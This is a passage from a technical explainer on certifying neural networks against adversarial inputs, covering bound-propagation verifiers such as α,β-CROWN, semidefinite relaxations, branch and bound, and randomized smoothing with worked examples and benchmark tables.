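The verifier needs l and u for each unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds l and u by treating each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and bounding it the same way, one layer at a time. This step takes most of the computation because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

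### Choosing the lower slope

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some are much better. Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. *Certified but Private* (2026) restates CROWN as using a slope of 0 or 1. The usual rule, which DeepPoly also uses, is to choose 1 if the neuron's range is mostly positive and 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the lines.

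The first neuron's range runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so this rule gives it a slope of 1. The resulting bound on the margin is −0.2, which is worse than the interval bound of −0.1. It comes from the corner (−0.6, 0.4), where z1 is −0.2 and the lower line allows y1 to be −0.2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The parallel line, with slope 11/12, gives about −0.18, and a slope of 0 matches the interval bound. The best slope is 1/12, which cancels x1 from the expression and raises the bound to −1/60, or about −0.017.

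Since the best slope depends on the whole network, α-CROWN searches for it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes its three steps for each layer: find the range of every neuron, draw the lines with adjustable slopes, and pass the result back to the input. The program then adjusts the slopes in the direction that raises the final bound, and repeats. It can stop at any time, because the bound is valid even if the slopes are not yet the best.

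### The convex barrier

A linear program can use several lower lines at once. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, give the constraints for an unstable neuron:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they confine z and y to a triangle, and the bent graph of the ReLU forms two of its sides. For the example network at radius 0.6, the linear program's minimum margin is again −1/60. It occurs at the input (−0.4, 0.4), where z1 is 0 and z2 is −0.8. Score A is 0.1 there and score B is actually 0, but the triangle allows score B to be as high as 0.117.

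No other choice of lines can improve on this. Fast solvers need a convex set, which contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so a relaxation that treats each neuron separately and uses the same ranges cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier. Tighter ranges would shrink the triangles, but the ranges in the example are already exact.

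The safe input at radius 0.6 is therefore out of reach for all such methods. With the best slope, or equivalently the linear program, the bound at radius r is

0.1 − (2r − 1)(4r − 1)/(4r),

which stays positive up to a radius of about 0.587. That is an improvement on the 0.55 from intervals, but it is still little more than half of the true safe radius.

### Relaxations that couple neurons

Adding the inequality y1 ≥ y2 is enough to certify the example. It holds wherever x2 is positive, and the first proof that the network is safe at this radius relied on it. Because the inequality involves two neurons, no set of single-neuron constraints can contain it.

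Multi-neuron relaxations, such as k-ReLU and PRIMA, look for constraints of this kind on small groups of neurons. Each group can take a lot of work, because k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of modes. There can also be many groups. One of the digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified had about 546 unstable neurons per image, which form nearly 149,000 pairs and 27 million triples. A practical tool therefore has to select the groups that are worth the work.

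Semidefinite relaxations couple all the neurons at once. They start from an exact description of the ReLU: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz. The last equation means that y is either 0 or z. It is quadratic, so the verifier makes it linear by replacing each product of two variables with a new unknown. It then has to relate each new unknown to the variables in the product, for instance the unknown for y1·y2 to y1 and y2.

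The relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang arranges all the products of pairs of variables in a square matrix. A matrix of true products has rank one, but that constraint is hard to enforce, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that if we expand the square of any weighted sum of the variables and substitute the matrix entries for the products, the result must not be negative.

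At radius 0.6, this relaxation gives the example network a bound of about −0.003, so it narrowly fails where the linear program fails by more. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, argue that the standard version leaves out constraints that a verifier needs, above all that the product of two non-negative quantities cannot be negative. In the example, such constraints settle the matter in four steps:

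1. Multiply y1 ≥ x1 + x2 by y2, which is never negative, to get y1y2 ≥ x1y2 + x2y2.
2. The second neuron's equation is y2² = x1y2 − x2y2. Substituting it for x1y2 gives y1y2 ≥ y2² + 2·x2y2.
3. Since x2 is at least 0.4 and y2² is not negative, y1y2 ≥ 0.8·y2.
4. Since y2 is at most 0.2, y1y2 ≤ 0.2·y1.

The last two lines together give y1 ≥ 4·y2, so the margin is at least 0.1. Each step is linear in the products, so a relaxation that includes these constraints certifies the input.

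| Method | Bound on the margin at radius 0.6 | Certifies radii up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with lower slope 1 | −0.2 | 0.533 |
| Intervals | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| Best slope, or linear program | −0.017 | 0.587 |
| Standard semidefinite relaxation | −0.003 | 0.598 |
| Exact answer | 0.1 | 1.05 |

The main drawback of full semidefinite methods is the size of the matrix. A digit-classification network with 784 inputs and 4,804 ReLUs needs a matrix with 5,589 rows, or about 15.6 million distinct entries. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at around 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation can handle millions.

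Zhang and colleagues speed up their tighter version by writing the matrix as the product of two thin ones. On 100 ReLU networks, its bound equalled the exact answer in 95% of cases, and the solving time grew in proportion to the network's size instead of with its cube. However, the solver can stop too early at a false minimum, giving a bound that is too high and might certify an unsafe input. The method therefore needs a second calculation to confirm that the minimum is genuine, and the bound can be used for certification only if that check succeeds.

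Maleki and colleagues introduce products only for selected pairs of variables and check each pair separately instead of the whole matrix. For each rival class, they also try fast methods first and use slower ones only where the fast ones fail. On a fully connected MNIST network, this certified as many images as a semidefinite verifier and cut the average time by up to 86%.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

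Branch and bound also gets past the barrier, because the verifier no longer needs a neuron's triangle once it splits that neuron into its two modes. Tjeng and colleagues' solver uses a linear program to bound each case, while α,β-CROWN (read "alpha-beta-CROWN") uses the faster bounds described above.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, print an account of the tool by its developers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists the same core components. A typical run on an image goes like this:

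1. Attack the input with projected gradient descent. If this finds an adversarial example, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on each margin with α-CROWN. If all are positive, the input is certified.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into the case where it is active and the case where it is inactive.
4. Bound both cases, discard any with a positive bound, and go back to step 3 with the rest.

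If no cases are left, the input is certified. The bound is fast to compute because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. A general linear-program solver is much harder to run in parallel.

In the example at radius 0.6, splitting the second neuron is enough, as it was for the exact solvers. With the right lower slopes, the fast bounds give the same 0.1 and 0.9 for the two cases.

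Splitting the first neuron works less well. If it is inactive, y1 is 0, and the upper line for the second neuron gives a bound of −0.1. This bound comes from the corner (0.6, 0.4), where z1 is 1, so the corner doesn't belong to this case. The program bounded the margin over the whole square without applying the condition that z1 is at most 0.

β-CROWN brings the condition in by putting a price on it. It adds β·z1 to the expression it minimises, where β is zero or more. For every input that belongs to the case, z1 is at most 0, so the added term cannot raise the margin and the bound remains valid. At the corner (0.6, 0.4), the term is positive and raises the value. The program adjusts β along with the slopes, and here the best price, 1/12, raises the bound from −0.1 to −1/60. This costs hardly more than an ordinary bound, because the region is still the whole square.

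Even the best multiplier does not settle this case, and the lower bound for the case where the first neuron is active also stays at −1/60. The split therefore doesn't improve on the bound α-CROWN had already found, and the program has to split the second neuron in both cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that how well the search scales depends on the rule for choosing which neurons to split.

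The number of cases can still double with every level of splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to limit this growth. When a network has few inputs, such as the aircraft networks with five, it is often better to split the input region itself into smaller boxes, which give narrower ranges for all the neurons at once. This approach is infeasible for an image with 3,072 numbers.

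A verifier can also use trial splits to find implications between neurons. In the example, making the second neuron active forces the first to be active too. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds such implications to α,β-CROWN, using a bound computation to find them and a logic solver to combine them. With this addition, α,β-CROWN proved more properties and took less time on average on four image benchmarks, with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Searching for the implications took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time.

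### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. For example, the inequality y1 ≥ y2 removes the linear program's false counterexample at (−0.4, 0.4). GCP-CROWN, an extension of the same tool, can include general cutting planes in the bound without calling a linear-program solver for each case. It gives each inequality an adjustable multiplier, as with the split conditions.

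Useful cuts are hard to find. BICCOS, a later extension, derives them from cases that the search has already settled. If no unsafe input has the first neuron inactive and the second active, that combination can be ruled out everywhere else in the search. With a1 and a2 as the 0-or-1 variables for the two modes, the cut is a1 ≥ a2. It is valid in the example but does not improve the bound, because both variables can equal 7/12 at the linear program's false counterexample.

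Cuts help on larger networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. BICCOS achieved higher certified accuracy than β-CROWN on all seven, by 2 to 6 percentage points. On the MNIST network, certified accuracy rose from 71% to 76%, close to the upper bound of 76.5%.

### Clip-and-Verify

The ranges l and u determine how loose each triangle is. They should become narrower as the search adds conditions, but recomputing them for every case is slow. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a full recalculation for a network with three hidden layers can take 10 seconds per case. Most programs therefore compute the ranges once at the start and keep them throughout the search.

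Clip-and-Verify uses the conditions to shrink the input region instead. In the example, β-CROWN's lower bound was −1/60 for the case where the first neuron is inactive. The condition for that case is x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at least 0.4, x1 can be at most −0.4, and since x1 is at least −0.6, x2 can be at most 0.6. This shrinks the square's width from 1.2 to 0.2. In the smaller square, z2 is at most −0.8, so the second neuron is inactive too and the margin is exactly 0.1, which verifies the case without another split.

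Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The program already has linear expressions for the hidden neurons from its first pass, so it only has to evaluate them again on the smaller box. In their example, this takes about 0.3 seconds instead of 10. In a deeper network, the program uses the linear bounds on a hidden neuron to convert a condition on that neuron into a condition on the inputs.

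Complete clipping does not round the remaining region off to a box. It finds the exact minimum of a neuron's linear bound a·x + c subject to a condition g·x + h ≤ 0. If the box has centre x̂ and half-width ε_j in direction j, that minimum is the largest value, over all prices β ≥ 0, of

(a + βg)·x̂ − Σ |a_j + βg_j|·ε_j + c + βh.

To bound z2 from above in the same case, the program minimises −z2, or x2 − x1. The formula becomes 1 + β − 0.6(|β − 1| + β + 1). When β is 0, it equals −0.2, which gives the old limit of z2 ≤ 0.2. It reaches its maximum of 0.8 when β is 1, so z2 ≤ −0.8. The formula is piecewise linear in β, so the program only has to check the points where the pieces meet. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a general solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round for the same task, with similar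 accuracy.

The gain depends on the problem. The following figures are for three benchmarks on which the program splits the input region:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without | Time with relaxed clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controllers (lsnc) | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft networks (acasxu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
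| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% in the first benchmark but cut the running time by only about a quarter. In the third, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time. Each case takes longer to process with clipping, so counting cases alone overstates the benefit.

Clipping helped most clearly on harder control problems, which required proving that a small simulated drone stays stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish one such proof within three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in about 58 hours, and with complete clipping in 22. For a larger range of states, it finished in time only with complete clipping.

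On the seven smaller image networks, clipping added at most one percentage point of certified accuracy when BICCOS was already in use. It helped more on larger networks, raising certified accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5% on a CIFAR-100 benchmark (small photographs in 100 classes) and from 69% to 72% on Tiny ImageNet. The upper bounds were 84% and 78.5%, so a gap of 18.5 percentage points remained on CIFAR-100.

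### Bounds for l2 distance

Most of these tools do best with l-infinity regions, because they use boxes to describe the values inside a network. The values that an l2 region can produce at the first layer form an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted ball. The lines that α-CROWN draws must hold over a box around that ellipsoid. Even if the ellipsoid were a perfect ball, the box's corners would be much farther from the center than the ball's surface, by the same square-root factor that separates l2 from l-infinity certificates (about 55 in 3,072 dimensions).

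SDP-CROWN, from 2025, reduces this error by combining bound propagation with semidefinite relaxation. It requires the lines to hold only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the neurons. If the true ellipsoid is narrow and tilted, the aligned one can be far too wide. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and also allow a wider choice of slopes. This would normally require enforcing a condition on a large matrix. They instead use a simpler test that implies the condition, comparing each diagonal entry with the other entries in its row.

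They tested the method on five networks whose training had not kept the Lipschitz constant small. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the upper bound from an attack:

| Network and l2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Earlier SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branching | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
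| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The new bounds without branching certify more images than β-CROWN does with up to 150 seconds of branching per image. On CNN-A-Adv they took about 25 seconds on average, against 122 for β-CROWN. The networks are the same in every column, so the difference comes entirely from the proofs. Judged by β-CROWN alone, the second network would have seemed to have almost no robustness, although at least 96.5% of the test images are safe. The gain without branching was smaller, at 2 to 11.5 points, on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, where the earlier method already did well.

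### Changes to a few pixels

An attacker might also change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The allowed region is then no longer convex. An image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, and a certificate against five-pixel changes must cover all of them.

Linear bounds are easy to apply when any five pixels may change. Once the verifier has a linear expression in the inputs, it calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the expression, then subtracts the five largest amounts from the expression's value on the original image. But the linear bounds on neurons inside the network must hold for every choice of five pixels, so the final bound is often too loose.

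*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to the choice of pixels. Some cases specify a pixel that the attacker may change. Others require at least a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a chosen group, so a single proof can cover many combinations. Before it starts, the program bounds a sample of cases to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be quickest. If it reaches a set of five particular pixels and still has no positive bound, it uses a mixed-integer solver for that set.

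With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds on average. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The images were mostly small, from MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, and the number of pixel sets rises steeply with image size and the number of pixels changed.

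### Proving several inputs safe at once

The methods so far verify each image from scratch, although a test set contains many similar images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a tool for proving several images safe together. BaVerLy follows the region around each image separately through the first layers, then merges the regions at a later layer, where images of the same class tend to have more similar representations. Merging them at the input would not work, because even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in the l-infinity norm, which is more than the usual radius.

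The merged region contains combinations of values that none of the images can produce, so it may appear unsafe even when every image is safe. When it does, BaVerLy removes the image that seems responsible, checks it alone, and continues with the others, which keeps the method complete. BaVerLy also uses earlier batches to set how many images to combine, because a batch that is too large has more unstable neurons and can take longer than proving each image separately.

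On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one with the same kind of mixed-integer solver. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and reduced the total time from 24 hours to 6.

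## How can random sampling certify a network too large to analyse?

The verifiers described so far compute their bounds from the network's weights, which becomes too slow or too loose on very large networks. Randomised smoothing does not analyse the weights. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The certificate relies on a proof that the vote can change only slowly as the input changes.

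*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that such a vote can justify, improving on the smaller radii from two earlier proofs. The method adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each input value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, is most likely to give to such a noisy copy of the input.

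### From a vote to a radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, no change to x with an l2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, turning a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is therefore 1.16.

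The proof looks for the base classifier that would make the vote as fragile as possible:

1. The attacker moves x by some δ of length r, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All we know about the base classifier is that it answers A on a share p of the original cloud.
2. The worst base classifier is the one whose A region loses the largest share when the cloud moves. At each point, compare the density of the moved cloud with that of the original. The ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction.
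3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about telling two distributions apart, the worst A region consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. These are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. To hold a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, the centre of the cloud is r closer to it, so A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

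If the base classifier is linear, its decision boundary is flat and the certified radius equals the true one. A proof that uses only p can't rule out this case, so it can't certify a larger radius.

Knowing the runner-up class's probability can increase the certified radius. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, the radius is 0.62, compared with 0.42 if we assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival.

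The formula can also be read as a Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. The noise sets this limit, so a tester who can only query the network does not need to know its Lipschitz constant. Hardly any noisy copies of the input fall in the narrow spike that could fool a tester of the original network, so the spike barely affects the vote.

### The certificate covers the vote, not the network

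The example network outputs B only in a wedge below x2 = −0.05, with its tip at (0.05, −0.05). With σ = 0.5, about 1.1% of the noisy copies of (0, 1) land in the wedge. So p is about 0.989 and the certified l2 radius is about 1.15.

Yet (0.1, −0.1), an adversarial example for the network itself, is only 1.105 away. The network classifies that point as B, but it classifies about 58% of the point's noisy copies as A, so the smoothed classifier still outputs A. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for the network deployed without the noise.

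### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often that class appears. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p and puts the bound into the formula. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains, returning no answer.

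Fewer copies give a smaller radius. If 11 of 1,000 noisy copies of (0, 1) get the answer B, the bound on p is about 0.975 and the radius is 0.98. With 100,000 copies and the same underlying probability, the radius is typically about 1.13.

The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the same answer, the bound on p is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. The radius then cannot exceed 3.8σ, even for a network that always answers A. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Graphs of certified accuracy therefore fall abruptly to zero at some radius. This drop comes from the limited sampling and may have nothing to do with the network.

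Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a 50-layer network on a 2018 graphics card. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Prediction without a certificate takes less computation, because the program only has to find the most common class. With 100 noisy copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per image. At σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

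An attacker can make the program abstain without causing a wrong answer. At (0.1, −0.1) in the example, a vote among 100 copies would usually be too close for the program to name a winner at α = 0.001. The certificate rules out a different winner within its radius, but not a win so narrow that the program abstains. Abstaining may itself be a failure in a system that must always act, such as a car's steering.

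The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise, so the program must draw new noise for every query. It further assumes that the noise follows an exact normal distribution, which computer arithmetic only approximates.

### Noise against accuracy

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the vote is useful only if the base classifier recognises noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a typical l2 length of 194, far more than the certified radius of about 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Accuracy on unaltered images still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

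Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii, but fewer images can be certified at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports this effect for one CIFAR-10 classifier, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 57.0% with σ = 0.25 but only 32.2% with σ = 1. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy is still 19.3% with σ = 1 but zero with σ = 0.25, which cannot certify any radius above 0.8.

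Sun and colleagues set a separate noise level, σ, for each image. One smoothed classifier chooses σ, and a second uses it to classify the image. The proof would fail if the choice of σ changed within the certified region, so the program also certifies that choice and reports the smaller of the two radii. The error probabilities of the two stages add up, so the method allows each stage half of α. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

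### Why the guarantee per pixel is so small

An l2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one colour value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them is less than one step of brightness each. The corresponding l-infinity radius is 1 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.0026, or 0.66/255.

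A certificate would need an l2 radius of about 12.2 to cover the common l-infinity limit of 8/255 on such an image. With 100,000 copies, that radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, where the whole range from black to white is 1, so the noise would hide most of the picture.

A better proof for Gaussian noise cannot remove this limit. Cohen and colleagues show that for any change with l2 length greater than R, there is a base classifier that is consistent with the observed vote but for which the change alters the smoothed prediction. The corners of the l-infinity cube lie outside the l2 ball of radius R, so the vote alone cannot certify them.

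Other kinds of noise have a similar limit. Suppose the base classifier adds or subtracts each of the d input numbers and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the right direction shifts the total by dε. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each number, the total has a standard deviation of at most σ√d for at least one choice of signs, because the average variance over all choices is dσ². The noise can therefore mask the shift only if σ is roughly ε√d or more. A certificate that assumes nothing about the base classifier must hold for this one too, so only a method that uses more information about the network could avoid the limit.

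Larger images can, however, tolerate more noise before their content disappears, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels turns an image 224 pixels wide into one 56 pixels wide with a quarter of the noise. A classifier that made full use of this could raise σ in proportion to √d, and its l-infinity radius would not shrink as d grows. In practice, researchers mostly use σ between 0.25 and 1 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

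### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier no longer has to be trained on noise. The two networks together count as the base classifier, and the certificate remains valid because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that good denoisers already existed. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove Gaussian noise. Its training images have the form

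√a × (image) + √(1 − a) × (noise),

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the training step increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the program finds the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a, and gives it to the diffusion model. On the model's own pixel scale, σ = 0.5 corresponds to a = 0.8.

Image generators remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues use only one. A single step is faster, and classifiers were also more accurate on the images it produced. They argue that all the available information about the image is already present at the first step, and that each later step adds a little fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that extra denoising steps make the result more variable.

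Combining a published diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a published classifier of 305 million, without retraining either, certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5. The best earlier figure was 57%. At a radius of 3, the combination certified only 13.1%, below the earlier best of 23.4%.

The remaining weakness is the denoiser's imperfect estimate of the noise, which leaves the classifier with images slightly unlike those it learned from. To address this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier on the result.

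*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) does without a separate denoiser. It trains one network to produce similar internal representations for clean and noisy versions of the same image, and then to classify them. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent:

| | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
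| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model*, deepest network | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Sun and colleagues, noise level chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The highest row comes from only 100 images, so its 74% has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points and does not clearly beat 71.1%. At a radius of 1.5, the lead is too large to explain easily by chance. In a like-for-like comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 56% at that radius, against 49% for the same kind of classifier trained on ordinary denoised images.

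All rows but the last also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each may use a different σ in each column, whereas a deployed system would have to choose one. Choosing σ for each image only partly solves this. With σ fixed at 0.5, the method that Sun and colleagues built on certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, which is better than their own method, but nothing at 2.0. The advantage of their method is that a single system covers the whole range of radii.

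### Cheaper certificates

*Robust Representation Consistency Model* also reports how long it takes to certify one ImageNet image. With 10,000 copies, the diffusion denoiser took almost 4 minutes. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes an extra vote, took 52 minutes. The paper's own smaller network took 6 seconds and certified 62.6% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 61.0% for the diffusion denoiser in the same comparison.

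*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. The method treats the network as linear near the input and calculates how the noise would spread through it. The paper reports a speed-up of nearly ten times, and of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, a linear model only approximates the network, so unless the method also bounds the approximation error, the resulting radius is estimated, as with CLEVER, rather than proven.

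Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly accept a weaker guarantee. Their program approves an input if a signal that takes little compute, such as the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input, exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand on a sample of unlabelled images, allowing for the worst change an attacker could make to each. On average, an attacker can change the network's answer and still have the input approved for at most 5% of future inputs.

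On ImageNet, at a small l2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each. With the shorter test, 56% passed with 51 runs each, 50 of which were used to find the answer. When images that fail the shorter test are then given the full certificate, 72% pass one or the other, with 829 runs per image.

The 5% is an average over images as they normally arrive. Unlike an ordinary certificate, it guarantees nothing about any particular image or class, and the true average can exceed 5% if the sample used to set the threshold was unlucky. An attacker who can choose which images to attack might concentrate on those the test wrongly approves.

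### Rotation, brightness and blur

A slight rotation or change in brightness can move an image far beyond any l2 radius in the table. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. To address this, *TSS* randomises the transformation instead of the pixels.

For brightness, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image that are lighter or darker by a random amount. An attacker's brightness shift and the random one add up to a single shift, as long as no pixel value is cut off at black or white, so the earlier proof applies to this one number. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. On an ImageNet image, a shift of that size is an l2 distance of about 180.

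The same approach works for contrast, blur and sideways shifts, where applying the change twice is also the same as applying it once with a different strength. The best noise distribution depends on the transformation. For Gaussian blur, an exponential distribution gives better certificates than a normal one.

Rotation is harder because the computer must fill each pixel of the rotated image by averaging neighbouring pixels, so rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it by 15. Li, Weber and colleagues sample many angles across the range and compute an upper limit on how far the image can move, in l2 distance, between one sampled angle and the next. If smoothing certifies a large enough region around each sampled image to cover those gaps, every angle in the range is safe.

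With this method, TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It was the first to achieve useful results of this kind on ImageNet. TSS handles scaling in the same way and also covers some combinations, such as rotation with a change in brightness. It doesn't cover rain and fog, because they have no such simple formula with one or two settings.

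### Stickers and other patches

An attacker with a sticker can change some pixels completely, but only in one place. A vote can guard against this too and needs no randomness.

Suppose the classifier receives only a vertical band of the image, 20 pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 such bands if they wrap around at the edge, and the classifier's answer on each band counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 bands, wherever it is and whatever it shows. In the worst case, the attacker moves 51 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 102. If the winner has 150 votes and the runner-up 40, the gap is 110, so the patch cannot change the answer.

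The program runs every band instead of sampling them, which takes only 224 runs and makes the certificate unconditional. However, each vote uses less than a tenth of the picture. Wider bands would make individual votes more accurate, but the patch would then overlap more of them. Two patches could overlap twice as many bands as one, so the certificate must state how many patches it allows as well as their size.

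### Text and language models

Gaussian noise can be added only to numbers, so a text classifier can instead delete words at random from copies of a message and take a vote among its predictions for those copies.

Suppose the program deletes each word with 90% probability, and 95% of the shortened copies get the answer A. An attacker now inserts k words. With probability 0.9^k, the program deletes all of them, and the remaining text has the same distribution as before the attack. A's share is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.9^k, which stays above one half for up to six inserted words, regardless of what they are or where the attacker puts them.

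In practice, the defender receives a message that may already have been altered and wants to know whether the original would have had the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the certificate must then cover the reverse change, so if the attacker inserts words, it must cover deletions. The guarantee is stronger for deletions here. If the received message has a 95% vote for A, a similar calculation shows that removing any 21 words cannot change the winner.

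To handle substitutions, the program can blank words out instead of deleting them. Replacing k words has no effect on copies in which all k are blank, so A's share of the vote falls by at most 1 − 0.9^k. If A starts with 95% of the vote, it therefore keeps its majority after five words are replaced.

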